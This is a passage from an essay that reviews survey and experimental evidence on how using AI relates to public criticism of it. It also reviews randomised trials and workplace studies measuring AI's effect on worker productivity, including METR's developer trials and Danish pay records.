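Heavy users are much less pessimistic than people who use AI less, both about AI in general and about its effect on education, where many of them have probably found it helpful. On jobs and privacy, the two groups are about equally pessimistic. If discomfort were pushing users to excuse the industry, they would probably excuse it for taking people's data as well as for damaging schools.

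Heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to expect a negative effect on jobs, but heavy users may be milder critics. Only 26 per cent of them expected a very negative effect, against 41 per cent of non-users. Non-users were also more often unsure, which lowers their share of critics.

*Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) shows a similar split between views of the product and views of the industry. It reports 14 surveys by the market research firm Conjointly between June 2023 and December 2025. On average, 44 per cent of people who had used ChatGPT agreed that AI software is trustworthy, compared with 20 per cent of those who hadn't. But users were about as likely as non-users to want governments to pause the development of more advanced AI until someone works out how to make it safe (59 and 61 per cent).

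### Why the gap can't show which came first

Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people may start using it because they already think well of it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses survey data from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and adjusts for age, education, income, politics and other characteristics. It still treats any link between use and opinion as purely descriptive. Two women of the same age, income and party can still differ in how much they distrust technology companies, and the more distrustful one is less likely to open an account.

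Distrust keeps some people away from chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February. About half never used chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and the next most common reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy. Part of the gap between users and non-users must therefore exist before people start using chatbots.

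Even where use does change opinions, it may do so because people learn what the tools can do, as Molly White did, rather than because of dissonance. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most non-users had a low opinion of both AI's abilities and its impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. Users were also much more likely to remember a good experience with it.

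Comparing all users with all non-users partly means comparing the young with the old. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older people, and that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. The gap between users and non-users may therefore look smaller than it is among people of the same age. Occupation may distort the job figures in the other direction, because programmers use AI heavily and have more reason than plumbers to fear it. Even within a broad occupational group, some jobs are much more exposed than others.

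### Evidence that follows the same people

Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether their opinions change after their use of AI changes. The most promising study of this kind is a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, which questioned Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, reports that data collection has finished and several analyses are in progress. Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, describes plans to test whether people who come to find their favourite AI more useful, or less creepy, then trust it more and hand it more decisions. The abstract gives no results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any on whether users became less critical.

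The panel may not be able to answer the question. Henestrosa (2025) notes in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* that it consists mainly of AI users and excluded non-users who did not intend to start. A change of opinion among those non-users would be the most informative. The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434, and people who had come to dislike AI may have been the quickest to leave.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. The dissonance argument predicts weaker negative attitudes, but it also predicts stronger positive ones, because people would be talking themselves into approval. The results look more like people getting used to AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot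 as more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it. These ratings don't measure what participants thought of the company that made it.

Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, but opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 percentage points, so opinion on AI can shift quickly when an issue gains public attention. The published tables don't show whether criticism fell more among people who started using AI between the interviews than among the rest.

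The closest thing to a direct test is a British experiment from July 2023, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The researchers gave 1,041 working-age adults three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

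People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, for themselves and in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Their fear of losing their own job did not change. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that using AI would make people more negative, so they were not looking for this result.

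This is good evidence that using AI can soften opinions, because enthusiasts couldn't choose their own group, but it is weak evidence that dissonance is the cause. Participants in the ChatGPT group had been told to use it, and they earned twice the usual fee whichever group they were in. Like the students Festinger paid $20, they could explain what they did without changing their opinions. The vast majority also found ChatGPT useful, which is a good reason to think better of it. The ChatGPT group supported government retraining programmes more than the group that worked unaided, so they hadn't stopped worrying about other people.

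The survey typically took 28 minutes, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23 per cent said they never used them. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) adds that the tools were still new in mid-2023, and that workers may feel more threatened as AI improves and more employers adopt it. Even if the effect of 5 to 10 points lasted, it would be less than half of the 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey.

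Another experiment found less of an effect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) gave people one of four AI tools to use in online discussions and asked their views of AI before and after. On at least one question, no tool made a statistically significant difference to their answers. Neither experiment selected people who already distrusted the industry and followed them for months, and no published trial seems to have done so.

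### What should happen as use spreads

The third prediction depends on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 300 of whom use AI. Of the users, 40 per cent are critical of it. Of the other 700 people, 60 per cent are. Overall criticism is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%

Now 300 more people, typical of the non-users, start using AI. If they adopt the views of existing users and nobody else changes, overall criticism falls to 48 per cent. For it to stay at 54 per cent, something else must raise criticism by six points in each group, to 46 per cent of users and 66 per cent of non-users.

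Opinion can also seem to harden when nobody has changed their mind. If the 300 newcomers are the less hostile non-users, half of them critical, and they keep their views, the share of critics rises in both groups, because the newcomers are more critical than the existing users but less critical than the remaining non-users.

| | Users who are critical | Non-users who are critical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
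| Before | 40% of 300 | 60% of 700 | 54% |
| After, if use softens the newcomers | 40% of 600 | 60% of 400 | 48% |
| After, if nobody changes their mind | 45% of 600 | 67.5% of 400 | 54% |

The reverse may have happened in the Annenberg survey, with some critics giving up AI between the spring and summer rounds. Over that period, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The share who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46 to 54 per cent among these non-users but fell among both light and heavy users. Critics who gave up AI would produce this pattern without changing their opinions, although the groups are small enough for chance to explain some of it.

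The expected fall in criticism is also small. Gottfried and colleagues report that ChatGPT use rose from 34 to 44 per cent of American adults in a year. Even if using AI caused the whole 25-point gap in the Annenberg survey, that rise would lower overall criticism by only 2.5 points, less than the survey's margin of error, so one year's polls can't refute the prediction. Since 2023 use has risen by at least 22 points, which on the same assumption should have lowered criticism by five or six points.

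Public concern about AI hasn't fallen. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports the share who think AI does more harm than good.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
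| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited, all adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center: the same, under 30 | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Gallup: more harm than good, all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: the same, under 30 | 30% | 36% | 47% |

Gallup's eight-point rise in the past year only returns the figure to its 2023 level. The change among young adults is more striking because both polls show it and it has continued for several years. Young people use AI more than older people do, so if using AI made people less critical of it, they should be among the first to become less critical.

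Under-30s also worry about AI's effect on work. In the Gallup survey, the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year. Using AI might have made them a little less critical of it while these worries made them much more critical. The trend doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that any such effect of using AI has been too weak to keep criticism down.

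Americans have also become less likely to say that AI is worse than people at driving and at giving financial or medical advice. Their respect for AI's abilities has grown along with their belief that it does harm, which fits the fears Hartley and colleagues found among workers.

The same thing happened faster in Slovenia. The Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana found that the share of internet users who use generative AI rose from 51 to 80 per cent in a year, while concern about its future grew. Among users, 42 per cent were concerned and 15 per cent enthusiastic. Trust fell among existing users as well as new ones, so the arrival of doubtful newcomers can't explain all of the decline.

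Two of the Slovenian results fit the dissonance argument better. Intensive users were more often enthusiastic (38 per cent) than concerned (19 per cent), and the share who thought there was too little regulation fell from 45 to 38 per cent. The first result could again be a selection effect, since people who dislike AI are unlikely to use it intensively.

### Silence inside professions

Criticism of AI may be common among the public but rare in the offices where people build AI, sell it or write about it, and national polls could miss this difference. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) finds that roughly 60 per cent of American employees in technology and mathematics used AI frequently by early 2026, compared with 15 per cent in hospitality, travel and food. If people judge which opinions are normal by what their colleagues think, these two groups will reach very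 different conclusions.

Axios' *The AI perception bubble* warns that communications staff, surrounded by people who use AI, can easily overlook how much others dislike it. It cites a survey by the software company Muck Rack in which 80 per cent of public relations (PR) professionals used generative AI, and one by the research firm Gartner in which half of American consumers preferred brands that keep it out of their advertising and other content for customers. The warning is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. A PR officer can use AI every day and still know that customers dislike it, and many of the consumers who object to AI in advertisements presumably use chatbots themselves.

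The technologist and blogger Anil Dash says in *The Majority AI View* (Dash, 2025) that engineers, product managers and others in technical jobs overwhelmingly agree that language models are useful, that the industry has absurdly overhyped them, and that companies are forcing them on everyone. He argues that they don't say so in public because, after years of layoffs, they fear that expressing anything less than enthusiasm will damage their careers.

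His evidence is his own conversations, in which he reports that "virtually 100%" of experts feel this way, but people who know his views may be more likely to agree with him, or to pretend to. Still, fear of the boss is a simpler explanation for silence than cognitive dissonance. Someone who is afraid would keep quiet in a meeting but complain in an anonymous survey, whereas someone who has resolved an inner conflict no longer has the doubt and would give AI a good report even in the survey.

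Researchers could tell these apart by asking technology workers anonymously what they think of their industry's claims and what they would be willing to say about them at work. If Dash is right, the two answers would differ widely, and investors who judge AI by what its engineers say in public would be missing some of the best-informed criticism. The criticism he describes is also more relevant to whether AI is a bubble than most poll questions are, because it concerns whether companies are promising too much.

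## Controlled trials: does AI save time, and can users tell?

Comparing work done with AI to work done without it usually gives the wrong estimate of how much time AI saves, because people choose AI for the tasks that suit it. Suppose a programmer gives her five simplest jobs to an AI tool and finishes them in 30 minutes each, then does her five hardest by hand in 90 minutes each. Her records show that work with AI goes three times as fast. But the simple jobs might have taken 30 minutes by hand too, in which case the tool saved her no time.

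People who choose AI also differ from people who don't. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had taken up coding agents, which are AI programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision, on their own initiative produced more than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But Anthropic also gave its own agent, Claude Code, to 400 researchers chosen at random from those who hadn't yet adopted one, and six months later they had submitted or posted no more papers than a control group. This suggests that at least part of the early adopters' lead probably came from the kind of researchers they were.

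Randomised trials avoid both problems because they assign AI to people or tasks at random. The groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance could produce. The trials provide the comparison that Bjarnason warns is missing when people try AI for themselves.

### The first trials

Economists started running such trials within months of ChatGPT's release. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) asked 453 college-educated professionals to write pieces typical of their work, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second of two pieces. This group took about 40 per cent less time than the others, and graders who didn't know who had used AI rated their writing 18 per cent higher. Weaker writers gained the most.

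Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and got quality ratings more than 40 per cent higher than those without it. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and could find the right answer only by reading the two together. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Many of them evidently couldn't tell that they should distrust GPT-4 on this task.

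Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2024) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed firm. The experiments covered 4,867 software developers, a random subset of whom got access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Developers who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks, measured by pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to approve. The estimate is imprecise despite the large sample, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

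All of these tools are now obsolete, and the trials had weaknesses even at the time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that laboratory tasks tend to be short, self-contained and similar to examples in the models' training data. In a well-known experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with Copilot built a very basic web server 56 per cent faster than those without it, but the training data probably included a great many such servers. Company experiments use real work but often rely on measures that AI can inflate, such as the number of pull requests, which doubles if a programmer splits the same work into twice as many requests.

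### METR's trial, step by step

Becker and his co-authors work at METR, the organisation that measures what AI models can do. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers had worked on their own project for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial ran between February and June 2025 and went as follows:

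1. Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked for jobs of at most two hours.
2. For each job, the programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for it.
4. The programmer did the job, usually while recording the screen. Where the coin allowed AI, any tool was permitted, including none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
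5. The programmer submitted the code, made any changes that a reviewer wanted, and reported the time spent before and after the review.
6. At the end of the study, all the programmers estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed.

Because the list of jobs was fixed before the coin flip, the programmers could not save the easier jobs for AI, and using AI could not increase the number of jobs on the list. The programmers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

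| Who, and when | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, forecast before each job | −24% |
| The programmers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the jobs done with AI were also slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 per cent, and adjusting for difficulty reduces it to 19. But even the low end of the interval is far from the 20 per cent speedup the programmers believed they had, so their mistake about AI is better established than the exact amount of time they lost.

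The recordings show that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the tool's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on jobs they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and think five probably contributed: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. They warn that they didn't have enough data to test each one properly.

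They also warn against generalising to newcomers or small new projects, where AI might have helped a lot. The programmers were hardly typical of software workers, and even less typical of office workers.

### One task in minutes

One job was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The programmer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the job to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

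If the coin had landed the other way and the programmer had finished in 40 minutes with AI, the tool would have seemed to save 20 minutes against the forecast of an hour. But the job took only 24 minutes by hand, so using AI would have added 16 minutes. Outside a trial, people have only the forecast to compare with.

The trial's averages give a similar picture for a job that takes an hour by hand:

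| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Actual time without AI | 60 |
| Forecast time with AI (24% less) | 46 |
| Actual time with AI (19% more) | 71 |
| Time that the user afterwards thinks it would have taken without AI | 89 |

The programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, which gives the last line, since 71 minutes is 20 per cent less than 89. They thought AI had saved them 18 minutes, when it had added 11. The perception gap is the time users think AI saved them minus the time it measurably saved, which here is 29 minutes on a one-hour job.

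The programmers judged time fairly well in general, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and how long the jobs took (1 would be perfect agreement). But they misjudged the effect of AI, and months of experience barely changed their minds. Some found the work less tiring with AI and may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this point.

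Cognitive dissonance doesn't seem necessary to explain the programmers' error. The outside experts had no choice of their own in the trial to justify, and their forecasts were further off than the programmers'. Users can also underestimate the benefit. The programmers who built Peng's web server with Copilot guessed afterwards that it had made them about 35 per cent more productive, well below the gain that Peng and colleagues measured. Users' reports are poor measurements, but they aren't always too high, so it would be wrong to mark every testimonial down by 39 points.

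People continue to report large gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

### The follow-up, and the people who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

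| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning programmers, the estimate changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, is wrong to say that the follow-up left their estimate "essentially unchanged". But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers its own data very weak evidence of how much time AI now saves.

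Programmers had become too attached to AI to be good subjects. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half of their jobs without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

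Leaving a few jobs out of a trial can badly distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would shorten eight of them by 5 per cent and the other two by half, saving 14 of the 100 hours. If the programmer leaves those two out, the trial measures a saving of only 5 per cent. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true gain for this reason, though only a minority of programmers and jobs seem to have been affected.

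Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Timing tasks relies on people doing one thing at a time, which agents have made less common.

The 19 per cent slowdown does not describe the AI tools of late 2026. By February 2026, METR believed that programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, and the models have improved greatly since. It is less clear whether programmers still misjudge how much time AI saves them. If the returning programmers now save 18 per cent, those who feel 20 per cent faster are about right, although the same estimate was wrong before. METR still regards self-reports of very large gains as unreliable.

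### Trials with agents in 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot designed to avoid the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one, which was to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

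That is a large difference between two models from the same company. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so we can't tell from it how much either model saves compared with doing the job by hand. The pilot also covered only a single task, in which a model can keep checking its work against a numerical score. That is rarely possible in a lawyer's or a manager's work.

Anthropic's trial with social scientists is closer to ordinary work, because the researchers pursued their own projects. Six months after the trial began, those given two free months of Claude Code had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not produced more papers. The extra projects may still become papers, since publishing in social science is slow, or they may never be finished. Anthropic sells the tool, which is a reason for caution, but its summary reports the lack of extra papers, a result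 that a company looking only for good publicity would probably have left out.

The trial tested the effect of being offered an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one. Of the researchers with free access, 34 per cent said they used AI for data cleaning, but so did 25 per cent of the control group. For checking whether results hold up under different assumptions, the figures were 39 and 28 per cent. If most people in both groups worked much as before, the 14 per cent average came from a minority whose habits changed a good deal. The same dilution is a problem for any trial run now, because a control group without AI is no longer easy to find, as it was in 2023.

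### What the trials leave out

METR's first trial counted the time that programmers spent revising their code after a review, but not the time that their colleagues spent reviewing it. The omission seems to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used work records from 718 firms and found that adopting agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 per cent but did not significantly raise the amount of finished work. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. The study did not use random assignment, but it covered the whole chain of work, which an experiment on individual programmers can't.

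AI also leads people to do work they wouldn't otherwise have attempted, and a trial with a list of tasks set in advance will miss most of it. But counting all the hours this work would have taken by hand overstates the benefit. Suppose a shop owner uses an agent to build a sales chart in one hour that would have taken her 20 by hand. If the chart is worth only three hours of her time, she gains two hours rather than 19, because she would never have made it by hand. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value. It uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs like the chart, where the speed-up greatly exceeds the gain in value.

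A large saving on some tasks may amount to little over a whole week. In a post on this problem, METR takes an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80 per cent, based on chat transcripts and a language model's guesses at how long people would have needed. Suppose the tasks affected make up 11 per cent of all work. In a 40-hour week that is 4.4 hours, and cutting it by four fifths frees 3.5 hours, or about 9 per cent of the week. If people instead go on spending 4.4 hours on those tasks and get five times as much of them done, a standard economic formula puts the gain in output at

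share of work × ln(speed-up) = 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 17%

METR thinks even 17 per cent is probably too high. People ask Claude for help with the parts of a task it does best, so it saves more time on those parts than it would on the rest.

AI's effect on how fast people work can improve or worsen with continued use. Users may get better at using AI, although METR saw no clear improvement over programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. They may also get worse at their own jobs. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned something new, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI scored lower on a test of how well they understood it, except when they had asked for explanations rather than simply handing over the work. A programmer who saves 20 minutes today may lose more time next month if they can't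 find a fault in the code, and a trial that ends with the task won't record that loss.

A trial that reports only time saved can't show whether the saving was worth the price of the tool. Trials usually give participants the tool for free, and a $20 subscription costs little next to a skilled worker's pay, but heavy use of the best models can cost much more. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per benchmark task. At that price, the model has to save 32 minutes per task for the employer to break even on someone paid $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second trial, or 11 minutes on someone paid $150 an hour. These were hard tasks on which the model wrote an unusual amount, and an everyday request costs far less, but an agent working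 for hours can easily run up similar costs.

### Why a 27-hour time horizon isn't a 27-hour saving

METR is better known for its time horizons, such as the 27 hours it reported in November 2026, than for its trials. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. People share the chart of these figures to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes, but the figures measure something narrower.

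To find a horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented b of 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 6¾ hours, and on 95 per cent of those that take under an hour and a half.

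So the 27 hours are a person's time on a task that the model fails as often as not. How much anyone saves depends on what happens around the attempt. Let T be the time that the task takes by hand, p the chance that the model succeeds, and c the time a person spends giving instructions and checking the result. If a failed attempt is useless and the person has to start again, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, and using AI saves time only if

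c < p × T

If an AI has even odds of completing a 27-hour task, using it saves time on average only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 13½ hours. The saving is very large when a computer can test the answer in seconds, but it can disappear when an expert has to read the whole answer, as it did for the programmers in METR's first trial.

A computer can check most of METR's tasks. The November report added some that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried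 to quantify the difference. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees.

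The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. This makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time shifted by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast, but much weaker evidence of what it can do at a given moment.

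*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tests comparing AI systems with one another often fail to measure their effect on users adequately, and recommends randomised trials with people instead. A US export-control order in June 2026 allowed a rougher test. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, so developers using it had to return to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a paper in which Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption to study how much the better model had been contributing. Developers got finished code into their projects at almost the same rate as before. However, the loss of access wasn't randomised, and some developers may have put off their hardest work until July. Starting to use an agent was associated with a much larger rise in finished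 code than moving to a better model.

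## Evidence from workplaces: surveys, company records and completed projects

People in a trial know that someone is timing them, and most trials end within hours or months. In ordinary work, the novelty wears off and colleagues have to deal with what the tool produces. Managers decide who gets AI, and few workplaces assign it at random, so researchers mostly compare people or firms that adopted it at different times.

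### A call centre that introduced AI in stages

In the best-known workplace study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond analysed the records of customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each written chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), which reviews such research.

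Because some agents got the assistant months before others, the economists could use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among agents with the tool − change among agents still waiting

In an invented example, agents with the tool go from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while agents still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2 because the company has also improved its manuals. The tool's effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.3 problems an hour, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 0.5. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which researchers can partly check in earlier records.

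*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained about a third, while the best agents gained little. The extra speed doesn't seem to have made the service worse. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents learned little from it. The Alibaba study suggests that AI can even disrupt the way top performers work.

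This is good evidence that gains can persist in a real job. But call-centre work is unusually well suited to AI, because similar problems come up every day and the AI can learn from the company's large stock of old conversations. The work is also unusually easy to measure, because companies can count problems resolved per hour, which they don't do for lawyers.

### Danish workers and their pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for gains across a much wider range of jobs. For the latest round of their survey, in late 2024, they invited 115,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared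 chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because they used these records, their main results don't depend on what workers believe AI has done for them.

Workers used chatbots much more when their employers promoted them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had tried one at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had tried one and 28 per cent used one daily, and 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

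Pay records show that by December 2024, AI users' earnings, hours and hourly wages had changed no differently from non-users'. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Daily users and people who reported large gains did no better. An earlier version of the study ruled out effects above 1 per cent (FlowingData, 2025), so the updated estimates are slightly less precise.

Pay is a poor measure of output, though. The earlier version put the average time saved at about 3 per cent of working hours. A matching rise in pay would have been large enough to detect, but the study could have missed a rise half that size. Employers may also have kept the whole gain. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check, because their data on company finances stopped in 2022.

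Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, about 30 per cent spent more time on the task that AI had shortened, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks. (People could give more than one answer.) Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Checking AI's output and making sure that people use it properly accounted for 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent still reported extra work because of AI, mostly dealing with pupils who had used it. An estimate based only on the time users say they saved would leave out this extra work.

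Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. There were too few of them to affect average earnings. Chatbots may also not have caused the changes, since ambitious people may both try new tools and look for better jobs.

The records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. They are strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but they don't measure what the tools of late 2026 are worth to an employer.

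### How much time Americans say they save

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run questions about AI in a national American survey. In November 2024 they asked people who had used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A third said an hour or less, and about a fifth said four hours or more. The average saving was 5.4 per cent of users' working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, most of whom hadn't used AI that week, was 1.4 per cent.

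To estimate how much time AI saves them, people must guess how long their week's work would have taken without it. METR's programmers made the same kind of guess about their own tasks, and thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The survey average could easily be wrong too, and it leaves out any time that colleagues lost. Still, the reported savings are strikingly modest. In one early trial, professionals finished writing tasks 40 per cent faster with ChatGPT, but users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their week in Denmark and about 5 per cent in the United States.

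Much of the difference arises because people spend little of their week using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of senior executives by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, found that the average executive used it for 1.5 hours a week. Even if each hour with AI replaced two hours of ordinary work, that executive would save only 1.5 hours, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. To save much more, people would have to use AI for far more of their work, or hand whole projects to agents that need little of their time.

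### What companies report

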